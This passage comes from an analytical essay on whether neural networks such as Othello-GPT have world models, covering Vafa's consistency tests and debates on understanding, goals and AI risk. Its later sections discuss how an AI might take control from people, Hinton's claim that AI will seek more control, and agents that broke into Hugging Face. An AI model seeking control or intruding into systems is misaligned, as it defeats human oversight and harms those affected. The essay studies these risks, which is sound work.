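In the last sense, which concerns only behaviour, a system has a world model if everything it does fits one underlying set of states. Whichever way the vacuum cleaner reached the sofa, it should then treat the same routes as open. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg object to purely behavioural definitions because a network could meet them by brute force. A program could play perfect noughts and crosses from a table of every possible sequence of moves, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. But consistent behaviour is easier to test than the other properties, and Keyon Vafa and his colleagues have developed tests for it.

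### Testing whether behaviour fits one set of states

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for which moves are possible in each state and where they lead. Computer scientists call such a world a deterministic finite automaton. Othello and street maps are examples. A network recovers the world if, after every possible sequence of moves, it allows exactly the continuations that the rules allow.

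Suppose there are four rooms in a row. A person starts in room 1 and can step left (L) or right (R), but can't walk through the walls at either end. The sequences R and RRL both lead to room 2, so a network that predicts the person's steps should allow the same continuations after both. But it might allow RR after R and not after RRL, perhaps because most people in its training data who turned back kept going left. That would be a failure of compression, because the network treats one state as two.

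The sequences R and RR lead to rooms 2 and 3. Both L and R are allowed from either room, so testing single steps can't show whether the network has confused the two rooms. Testing two steps can, because RR is allowed from room 2, but from room 3 the second step runs into the wall. If the network accepts RR from both rooms or rejects it from both, it has failed to draw a distinction that the rules require.

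Vafa and colleagues score a network on both requirements. For compression, they give it two sequences that reach the same state and check whether it allows the same continuations after each. For distinction, they give it sequences that reach different states and calculate precision, the share of the differences the network draws that are real, and recall, the share of the real differences that it draws. A network needs to do well on both tests. One that always allowed both steps would get a perfect compression score, because it would never treat one state as two, but its distinction recall would be zero.

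In theory, a network that is right about every next move has recovered the whole world, but being nearly always right is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that chose columns at random would know nothing about the board and would still almost always make a legal move. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of positions.

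Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, wrote each route as a list of compass directions, and trained networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest paths, another from "noisy" shortest paths, and a third from random walks. For the noisy paths, they altered the street lengths to imitate traffic.

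All three networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The first network found the true shortest path 97% of the time. A linear probe could read the current intersection from each network's activity in more than 90% of cases. Vafa and colleagues then applied their new tests to all three, and to the two original Othello networks.

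They also added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, a program replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, and the network had to carry on from there. The last three columns give the share of routes or games that were still valid.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% chance per step | 10% chance per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
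| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

Quanta Magazine describes the detour test as blocking 1% of the streets, after which performance "cratered". Performance did fall sharply for the networks trained on shortest paths. One of these was trained on true shortest paths, which averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance of a detour at each step would leave roughly two thirds of such routes without any detour. In a harsher version of the test, where each detour took the legal turn the network ranked lowest, 66% of that network's routes were valid. A single detour therefore seems to have made the route invalid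 in most cases. The network trained on random walks was hardly affected, and still completed 97% of its routes when half its choices were overruled at random.

The compression test is very strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one sequence, and the pair of sequences failed if the network gave any step in any of the 30 a probability below 1% after the other sequence. A route can have nearly 100 steps, so a small discrepancy had many chances to cause a failure. The random-walk network scored 100% on single steps and 50% on full continuations. But Vafa and colleagues also checked whether occasional errors could explain the failures. They used the network's routes to reconstruct the map of Manhattan it seemed to be following. This map contained streets with impossible directions and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. When they introduced errors into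 correct routes at the network's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like the real one.

Even so, the compression score did not reliably predict how well a network handled detours. The random-walk network failed the compression test for half of the states but rerouted almost perfectly. The distinction scores matched the detour results better.

The scores for networks trained on sensible behaviour have another problem. A network trained on shortest paths has no pointless turns in its training data, so it is right to give such turns a low probability. The recall score penalises it for this, and penalises the championship network for treating terrible Othello moves as unlikely. The detour results don't have this problem, because those networks went on to choose illegal moves themselves. In Li and Hopkins's original tests, the championship network's top-ranked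 move was illegal in about 5% of positions from real games, yet every game was legal when the network chose all its own moves, presumably because it kept to sequences like those in its training data.

In both domains, networks trained on random behaviour learned more of the underlying rules than networks trained on purposeful behaviour. Random games are full of odd positions, and guessing what a sensible player would do doesn't help predict them. Human text is purposeful, like the championship games, but it is also far more varied, and we can't tell from these experiments whether purpose or variety matters more for a language model.

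Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a complete answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, which gave it a compression score of 0.21. Its distinction recall was 0.56. All eight models are now at least two years old, so current models may score differently.

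### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A network can also have a consistent model of one task and fail to apply it to the next. Physics is a natural place to test this because Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be by fitting ellipses to their orbits, but people needed Isaac Newton's laws to explain the ellipses and answer other questions about motion. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, calls Newton's *Principia* the first unified mathematical world model.

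Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted their positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means that predictions account for all the variation). They then asked what it would learn from a little data about something new. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

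F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A system that already tracked masses and distances should need few examples to learn this. Vafa and colleagues retrained the network on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

They next retrained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all nonsense. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had built separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

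Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and argued that retraining had destroyed the knowledge it was meant to reveal. They left the original network unchanged and trained a linear probe to predict the force. On unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the retrained network's own predictions. Every star in the retraining data had the same mass, and the network lost some of its information about speed and distance as it adapted to these narrow examples.

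They also found the opposite error. When networks had learned to simulate supernovae badly, a linear probe correctly detected little knowledge of the physics in them. Full retraining produced a correlation of 0.71, which wrongly suggested that a network already knew the physics, when it had learned it during retraining.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and calculating gravity requires accurate distances. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates, with some noise added to keep small errors from building up. A network given the last 100 positions represented the size and shape of the ellipse, as Kepler would have,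 with an R² of about 0.998. One given only the last two represented the force, with an R² of about 0.999. The ellipse network made better long-range predictions.

The replies show that networks like the original one contain rough information about forces. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, and the long-memory network of Liu and colleagues reached about 0.9. But both replies relied on probes, and neither altered the force information inside a network to see whether its predicted orbit would change. They therefore don't show that the networks use this information. They also don't fully answer the original complaint, because people often adapt a trained network to a new job by retraining it. If retraining erases what the network learned about gravity, that knowledge can't help with the new job, although retraining on a wider range of stars might preserve it.

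### Othello-GPT by all five standards

The table judges the network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on random games.

| Sense of "world model" | Who uses it | Does Othello-GPT have one? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that researchers can decode and the network uses | The Othello researchers; Li, Viégas and Wattenberg | Yes | Linear probes read the board, and editing it changes the predicted moves. |
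| Compact, abstract and easily queried model | Mitchell | Not shown, and doubtful | The network seems to use many local rules, tied to particular squares of one board. |
| Explicit, stable, updatable record | Marcus | Partly | The board is accurate after nearly every move, but no component is dedicated to storing it. |
| Predictor of the next state from a state and an imagined action | LeCun | Partly | Adding a move to the list produces the new board inside the network, but the network never tries out moves to choose between them. |
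| Behaviour consistent with one set of states | Vafa and colleagues | Yes, very nearly | It scored at least 0.98 on compression and distinction. The championship network fails. |

The answer in LeCun's row depends on how much of the planning one expects the network itself to do. An outside program could append each possible move to the move list, read the resulting boards with a probe and choose the best one. Othello-GPT would then serve as LeCun's F. Nothing in the network does this by itself. The high error rates that Yuan and Søgaard report for two moves in a row also suggest that a program looking several moves ahead might be unreliable.

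The last row would be less favourable if the test included new tasks. In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained new networks on Othello. They then randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to each board and retrained the networks to predict these labels from small samples. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. A transformer, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, scored 0.703 on this measure after learning Othello and 0.708 without that training. Learning Othello also made it worse at telling different boards apart.

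Vafa and colleagues suspect that the networks group boards by which moves are legal. When they retrained one to draw the board, it often got squares wrong, yet the legal moves on its incorrect board matched those on the real one. This fits the training task, which rewards a network only for predicting legal moves. But the result may not carry over to Othello-GPT, whose moves were legal 99.99% of the time. They put the rate for their own networks at about 90% in one passage and nearly 100% in another.

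### Which disagreements are about words

Ng and Mitchell disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation. They could settle much of their remaining disagreement by testing how much extra training the network needs to play on a ten-by-ten board.

Marcus's position also allows for the Othello result. He calls it the only solid case he has seen of a generative AI system reliably maintaining a full model of even modest complexity, though he still refers to an "alleged" world model. He disagrees with people like Ng about whether language models do anything similar in richer domains. He describes ChatGPT correctly explaining that a queen can't jump over a knight and then making that very move in a game. This shows that whatever the model had in place of a board was unreliable, but it may still have had one, since a network using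 a slightly wrong board would also make illegal moves. How often this happens can be tested, but Marcus's examples are from 2025 and would need repeating on newer systems.

When LeCun denies that language models have world models, he is talking about the effects of actions. His denial is compatible with the findings that a probe can find a board and that swapping "spider" for "ant" changes an answer, because those results concern the present state. But he also claims, in the report from Brown University, that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and Hinton's supporters could dispute that on the evidence. An experimenter could test the claim by having an agent predict the result of each command before running it, then counting the errors.

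Some people use the term in the same sense and still disagree. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, claims that a network trained to predict text learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world and of people. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell quotes this as a claim about the kind of world model she means, but thinks the evidence for it is weak.

### What each sense predicts about unfamiliar situations

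Arguments about catastrophe depend on how a system will perform in situations unlike its training. No AI has ever taken control from humanity, so a system could hardly do it by following familiar examples. People who worry about unreliable systems also worry about how they will handle new situations. But situations can be new in different ways, and the five senses of "world model" aren't all relevant to the same kinds of novelty.

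The mildest case is an unusual sequence of events under the usual rules, such as a detour. Consistent behaviour is the most direct evidence here because it is what the tests look for. Finding a state that the network uses also helps, since Othello-GPT picked the right moves even on edited boards that no game could reach. A probe alone is much weaker evidence, because probes could read the intersection from the same taxi networks that failed on detours.

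An explicit record helps a system keep track of new facts, such as a change of address, over a long period. It doesn't help much if the rules change. A chess program keeps a perfect record of an eight-by-eight board, but its programmers would have to rewrite parts of the program for a larger board.

A new task in a familiar world is harder, but LeCun's kind of model should do well, because a planner can search for actions that serve a new objective without relearning what the actions do. The planner will still fail if the model's predictions are wrong in the situations that the new objective leads to. World models in the other senses give less reason to expect success. The retraining experiments suggest that a state a network uses for one task may be useless for another, and consistent behaviour on the original task doesn't guarantee that the network will apply its knowledge to a new one.

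Only a world model in Mitchell's sense would lead us to expect a system to cope with new rules or a new environment, which is the hardest case. *Critiques of World Models* (2025) argues that a world model could help a machine act in unfamiliar environments, much as a skilled gamer who becomes a drone operator can draw on knowledge of how things respond to controls. A system with such an abstract model could be much more capable in an emergency, or in a conflict with people, than its record on familiar tasks would suggest. But a model in Mitchell's sense is also the hardest to establish, partly because she would count adapting to new situations as evidence of one. If we infer the model from a system's ability to adapt, we can't then use the model as independent evidence that the system will adapt.

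Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has found the underlying law, as Newton did, will work in radically new cases where a curve-fitter fails. Their experiments don't test this, and their own Newtonian network would probably fail a simple version of the test, in which the star has a different mass. All its training orbits were around a star of the same mass, and two positions are enough to work out a planet's speed but not how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls on it.

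## Understanding: whether a world model amounts to it, and whether risk depends on it

People who move from world models to alarm usually get there by way of the word "understanding". Their argument has four steps:

1. The network has a world model.
2. To have a world model is to understand.
3. A system that understands can become dangerously capable.
4. So the risk is real.

Othello-GPT satisfies the first premise in the working sense, and the "spider" and "France" edits suggest that large language models satisfy it for some subjects. The four-step argument has two gaps however "understanding" is defined. First, the best-documented world model belongs to a small network that handles one board game, while people fear a much larger system that may not exist yet. Second, capability is only part of Carlsmith's argument, which also needs a system with the wrong objectives and people who deploy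 it. The four-step argument could therefore establish at most that a system might be able to do great harm, and even that depends on "understand" meaning the same thing in the second and third premises.

### Ng, Hinton and Rosenberg

In *Does AI Understand the World?*, a letter in an August 2023 newsletter, Ng accepts the first two premises but does not discuss danger. He warns that whether AI understands is a philosophical question, because no widely accepted scientific test can tell real understanding from the appearance of it. Besides Othello-GPT, he mentions that a model trained to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages, which he finds hard to explain unless the model understands something.

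Lang (2023), in *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk from AI*, quotes Ng writing in June 2023, "Honestly, I don't get how AI poses this risk." In October, SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him accusing large technology companies of stirring up fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. Analytics India Magazine reports that Ng and Hinton agreed in their conversation that AI researchers needed a consensus like the one among climate scientists, and that Hinton worried that divided experts let other people pick whichever opinion suits them. The two agreed about understanding, but this did not bring their views on extinction risk any closer.

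Hinton appeals to AI's understanding mainly to counter a reason for staying calm about the risk. In the abstract of his MIT talk, *Living with Alien Beings*, he says he will explain why the public isn't more scared of an AI takeover. He blames the beliefs that language models are just stochastic parrots and that AI systems can't have subjective experiences, emotions or genuine desires. This explanation fits poorly with a survey that Millière and Buckner (2026) cite in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, in which 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT.

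Hinton argues that models must understand text, because they could not otherwise predict the next word so well. This is false as a general rule, since Vafa's taxi networks predicted legal turns almost perfectly while following an incoherent map of Manhattan. Hinton could reply that human text is much harder to predict than taxi routes and offers fewer shortcuts. But his alarm does not rest on understanding alone. He also predicted, in the New Statesman in 2023, that AI systems will seek more control in order to achieve the goals people set them.

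The technologist Louis Rosenberg takes the argument furthest. In an essay for Big Think, he complains that talk of stochastic parrots is giving the public "a false sense of security" about superintelligence, and he cites the Othello work as early evidence against the parrot view. He says the work studied large language models "trained only on language describing the rules" of the game. But Othello-GPT was not a large language model, and its training data contained only lists of moves, without rules or descriptions.

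The mistake matters because the network Rosenberg describes, one that read the rules in English and then kept track of a board, would have turned a verbal description into a working model. That would be a worrying ability in a system that has read most of the internet. Othello-GPT instead learned the regularities of the game from millions of examples of play. Rosenberg's next piece of evidence, the places and dates that researchers extracted from a language model, is closer to what he needs, but Gurnee and Tegmark's work shows only that the information is present in the model and can be extracted.

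He also describes asking Google's Gemini 3 how to change a truck's tyre with a broken wrench, a rusty pipe and some household objects. Its answer was to pack the pipe with a water bottle or rolled-up pages, wrap it in duct tape and use it as a handle. Rosenberg considers this creative but admits he can't guarantee that the training data contained nothing similar. He doesn't report trying the repair.

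His own theory of intelligence also weakens his use of Othello-GPT. He argues that intelligence lies in the feedback process that works on encoded information, checking for errors and trying again, and not in the encoding. If so, finding a board encoded inside a network is weak evidence of how intelligent the network is, and even weaker evidence of how dangerous a larger one might become.

### Three senses of the word

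In The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li tells a story that helps separate the things people mean by "understanding". Two friends play Othello and call out their moves. A crow outside the window can hear them but can't see the board, and after many games it starts calling out legal moves. The friends find two kinds of seed on its perch, arranged in a grid that matches the current position. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

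If understanding means having the right internal structure, the crow understands the position, because it keeps a record of the board and uses it. The seeds are on the perch, but they stand for the network's internal activity. If understanding means reliable competence, the answer depends on the task. The crow is competent at finding legal moves, but Li points out that it may have no idea what makes a move good. If understanding means a conscious grasp of meaning, the seeds don't help, because the friends can't learn from them whether the crow knows it is following a game. Li doesn't comment on whether the crow "understands".

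Hinton and his critics aren't always arguing about the same sense of "understanding." In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus added comments to a transcript of the interview. In one, he doubted that an agent with "such a loose grip on reality" could be called all that intelligent. Later, the interviewer asked Hinton whether AI systems have experiences of their own, and Hinton answered, "In the same sense as people do, yes." Both could be right, because Marcus was questioning reliability while Hinton was talking about consciousness, and a conscious being can be unreliable.

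### The Chinese Room and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that a machine could do everything right and still understand nothing. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes to the rules and passes back other shapes, which happen to be answers as good as a native speaker's. He has no idea what any of it means, and Searle concluded that a computer doesn't either, because it also does nothing but manipulate symbols according to rules. (In Ng's retelling the man translates the Chinese into English. That would spoil the argument, because he could then read what the Chinese meant.)

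Ng gives the usual objection, known as the systems reply. The man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook and paper does, just as Ng's brain understands machine learning although none of its neurons do. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and follow it in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say he would have a second system running in his head, which does understand it.

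Othello-GPT can't settle this dispute, because Searle put no limit on what the rulebook contains. It could tell the man to draw a grid of 64 squares and update it after every symbol, and he could do so without suspecting that he was following a game. Searle's argument implies that no world model amounts to understanding in his sense, and any error in it would be philosophical, so probing a model could not reveal it.

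Searle also remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched. Simulated understanding can still do harm, because a simulation that outputs information can produce the real thing. A program that simulates a mathematician proving a theorem produces a real proof, and one that simulates a hacker can produce working code. Searle stipulated that the room answers questions as well as a Chinese speaker would, which would include a question about how to break into a bank.

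The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told a different story in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, and it handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, so it can only reply with something vague and encouraging. Later a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to suggest.

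Behind the story is the argument that Bender used again in the "stochastic parrots" paper, that a learner can't get meanings from forms alone. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of things people might intend to communicate. Meaning is then a relation between the two:

M ⊆ E × I

Understanding an expression means recovering the intention behind it, and most intentions concern things outside language, such as coconuts. The octopus is presumably conscious, but it lacks a connection between the words and the world.

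Unlike Searle's room, which never gives a wrong answer, the octopus fails when something new happens. The story therefore implies a prediction about competence, which has held up poorly, since a current chatbot will give sensible advice about fending off a bear with sticks. Bender and Koller's defenders can fairly say that the web is full of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's conversations to learn from. But in saying so they concede that a system with enough text can do much of what the octopus could not. Bender and Koller's argument also applies only to systems trained solely on linguistic form, and many current systems also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers.

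Some philosophers think that a language model's words can have meaning. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who draw on Saul Kripke's theory of names. According to Kripke, people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about, because their use of the name belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to that person. A language model's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts in the same way. But if such a chain is enough for reference, being able to refer to something reveals very little about competence, since someone who has overheard the word "quark" can refer to quarks without knowing any physics.

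### Grades of internal understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) think that it is no longer useful to ask for a yes-or-no answer on whether these models understand. The two philosophers start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections", and they look for three grades of understanding in a network's internal structure.

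Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge, even in answers to unrelated questions. Asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it answered, "The Golden Gate Bridge itself." Patterns shared across languages would also help to explain Ng's observation about instructions.

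State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. Some facts change, and Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a network that tracks changing facts is Othello-GPT, which has to update its representation of the board after every move.

Principled understanding, the highest grade, means finding the rule behind a collection of facts. Their example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For instance, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. The network soon got its training examples right but did badly on sums it had not seen, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

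Nanda and colleagues worked out what had changed. The network was treating each number as a rotation around a circle and adding two numbers by combining their rotations. It then gave each possible answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and k is a whole number that sets how fast the rotation goes. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Because a full turn brings the rotation back to where it started, the network never has to calculate a remainder.

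This method would be fragile with a single value of k. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. With k = 20, the same wrong answer scores only 0.44, but an answer that is off by 17 scores 0.998. That answer scores only 0.59 with k = 1, so adding the two scores puts the right answer well ahead of both wrong ones. The network combined five values of k.

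A network that uses this rule can do sums that weren't in its training data, which a memorised table can't. Its understanding is still narrow, because a circle with 113 steps is no use for remainders after division by 114. The network learned the rule only when the training penalised large parameters, which tends to remove memorised answers once they are no longer needed. So a network that makes good predictions hasn't necessarily learned a principle.

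Beckmann and Queloz also note that networks often work without a single compact rule. Othello-GPT seems to track the board with a patchwork of local rules, and large language models often work similarly. Claude 3.5, for example, added 36 and 59 by combining one mechanism that put the sum at roughly 92 with others that worked out its final digits. Mitchell treats this messiness as evidence against understanding. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need compact rules because they can keep only a few things in mind at once, whereas a network can run thousands of rules in parallel. They accept that the result is very unlike human understanding and call such systems "strange minds".

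### Which sense matters to risk

The two premises about understanding fare differently depending on the sense of the word.

| Sense of "understanding" | Is having a world model enough for it? | Would it make a system more dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal structure | Yes, for whatever the model covers | Only if the structure makes the system competent at something dangerous |
| Reliable competence | No: the taxi networks represented their location but failed after detours | Yes, if the competence is in areas such as hacking or strategy |
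| Conscious grasp of meaning | Not according to Searle, and the experiments can't show otherwise | Not by itself: the Chinese Room gives the same answers either way |

No row has a plain yes in both columns. The argument seems to work when "understanding" changes meaning between premises. In the second premise it means internal structure, which the Othello experiments support, and in the third it means reliable competence, which would matter for risk. Connecting the two requires showing that the structure produces the competence.

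One response is to set understanding aside and discuss only competence. A chess engine can beat any human whether or not it understands chess. It represents the board and calculates ahead, so it has more of a world model, in LeCun's sense, than Othello-GPT, but it threatens nobody because it can only play chess. The smallpox virus had no representation of anything, yet it killed hundreds of millions of people. A catastrophe therefore doesn't require understanding, and a system with an excellent model of one domain isn't necessarily dangerous outside it.

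Consciousness matters even less to risk on this view. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a commentary on one of his interviews, accepts much of his alarm but concludes that "Whether AIs are conscious will not settle whether they are dangerous." The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so whether or not they were conscious. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. If the consensus is wrong, people may have moral duties to these systems, but consciousness would not make the systems better at writing malware.

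The virus is a weaker example than it looks, because it spread by methods that natural selection had found over a very long time and could not work out a response when people developed a vaccine. An AI system trying to take control from people would face opponents who notice what it is doing and change their plans. It would have to solve new problems, including any that people invented specifically to stop it, and understanding, in the sense of internal structure, is relevant to that. A network that has memorised a table of sums modulo 113 does as well on those sums as a network that has found the rule, but only the one with the rule will get unseen sums right.

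On this view, competence still does the damage, and internal structure is evidence of how far that competence extends. Such evidence is useful because test scores can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Buckner distinguish performance, how well a system does on a test, from competence, what it is able to do. A model may pass because the test questions were in its training data, or fail because of some incidental feature of the test.

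Researchers can sometimes test whether a model has memorized its answers without examining its internal structure. In 2022, Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google trained a language model to solve mathematics problems. They searched its training data for the 100 problems on which it did best and found none of them. They also changed the wording and numbers in some problems, and the model did no worse. Nobody can run a similar test of a model's ability to take over a country, so evidence about internal structure may be more useful for judging the most dangerous abilities than for judging mathematical ability.

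Finding a general principle inside a model is far from conclusive evidence that the model will answer correctly. Kim and colleagues, whom Millière and Buckner cite, found that language models can form a general mechanism for judging whether a syllogism is valid, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it. A model is more willing to accept a valid argument about apples and edible fruit than an equally valid one which claims that apples are "institutions". A model can also give correct answers without a general principle, since a large enough collection of crude rules can cover many new cases. Finding only crude rules inside a system would therefore not make it safe to assume that the system will fail when it matters.

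### A reason for caution about limits

Findings such as Othello-GPT are a good reason to be careful about declaring what language models can't do. This conclusion is more modest than Hinton's or Rosenberg's, and easier to defend. In 2021 Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that neural networks couldn't draw the inferences that people use to interpret sentences in context. One of their examples was "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow", paired with a version ending in "quick". To work out whether "it" is the cat or the mouse, a reader has to know something about chases. By 2023 ChatGPT could interpret both sentences correctly, although it still failed a subtly harder version.

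People often base such predictions on the training task, reasoning that a network that learned to predict words can do nothing else. Millière and Buckner call this reasoning the "redescription fallacy", and Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample to it.

The same caution applies to impressive discoveries. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote that the tower was across from St Peter's Basilica, as though it had a concept of the tower and had moved it. But Jacques Thibodeau found that the edit had little effect unless the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". A prompt about a famous tower in Rome didn't seem to bring up the Eiffel Tower. Wright (2026) argues that it is hard to predict exactly how these networks will behave because it is so hard to understand what happens inside them.

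This uncertainty undermines one reason for calm, the belief that a text predictor could never become capable enough to be dangerous. Rosenberg can fairly call that belief a false sense of security, although he gets the experiment wrong and undermining the belief does not by itself justify alarm. People who are calm because they doubt that AI systems will turn against humanity, or because they trust engineers to contain them, can accept everything the experiments found. Ng, for example, thinks that language models already understand the world to some extent, so his calm never depended on their being unable to.

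## Goals: why a model of the world is not yet an agent

Othello-GPT plays legal Othello, but it would lose to anyone with a little skill. Its training games were random, so it predicts best by giving every legal move the same probability. After E3 and D3, for example, Black has five legal moves, and the ideal output gives each a probability of 0.2, even if some are bad moves. Nanda and colleagues contrast this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play strategic moves to win.

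Othello-GPT therefore tracks the game without trying to win it. A system that took control from people would also have to choose its actions for their consequences.

### One model, opposite agents

A short formula separates the parts. Let T be a world model in LeCun's sense, which predicts the state T(s, a) that will follow action a in state s. Let U be a score, a rule that gives every state a number. An agent picks the action

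a* = argmaxₐ U(T(s, a))

which means the action whose predicted result has the highest score.

After the moves E3 and D3, each side has three discs and it is Black's turn. Let U be the number of black discs minus the number of white ones, as a crude measure of who is winning.

| Black's move | Discs that turn black | Board after the move | U | U with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | D3 | 5 black, 2 white | 3 | −3 |
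| C3 | D3, D4 | 6 black, 1 white | 5 | −5 |
| C4 | D4 | 5 black, 2 white | 3 | −3 |
| C5 | D4, D5 | 6 black, 1 white | 5 | −5 |
| C6 | D5 | 5 black, 2 white | 3 | −3 |

With this score, the agent plays C3 or C5. If we reverse the sign of U, so that losing scores well, it plays C2, C4 or C6. T is the same in both cases. If we delete U, the model still predicts five boards, but it gives no reason to prefer one move to another. (Good players don't count discs this early. They look many moves ahead, which means applying T repeatedly and scoring the position at the end, but the sign of U can still go either way.)

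A researcher who probed both agents for the contents of the board would get the same answers, and editing each agent's internal board would change its moves. Experiments like those on Othello-GPT can therefore show that a system has T without settling U.

The network trained on championship games is a less clear case. Nobody rewarded it for winning, but it learned to predict people who were trying to win, so its predictions should tend to be good moves. If those people had been trying to lose, it would have learned to predict blunders.

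T does restrict U in one way, because an agent can only aim at things its model represents. A system whose model covers only a board can't aim to impress its opponent or to stay switched on. A richer model makes more goals possible without giving the system any of them.

### Intelligence and goals

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general version of this point the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant system might devote itself to counting grains of sand. In the formula, a better T makes an agent better at pursuing U but doesn't change U.

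In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering, which means finding actions that bring about a chosen outcome. Good predictors tend to agree, because their predictions can be checked against what happens. But two players who agree exactly on how a move to C3 would change the board can still want opposite results.

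Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people use it to support a much stronger claim about how likely hostile AI is. This criticism is fair, because a highly intelligent system whose goal is human welfare is just as possible as one whose goal is counting grains of sand. The thesis implies that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it doesn't predict which goals training will produce.

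Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the orthogonality thesis can't support an argument for existential risk. In their reconstruction, the standard argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. Escaping human control takes general intelligence, which covers everything people can do and more. The second premise is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. A generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals, as people do, and give up the monstrous ones, whereas a purely instrumental Go program would deal only with the game.

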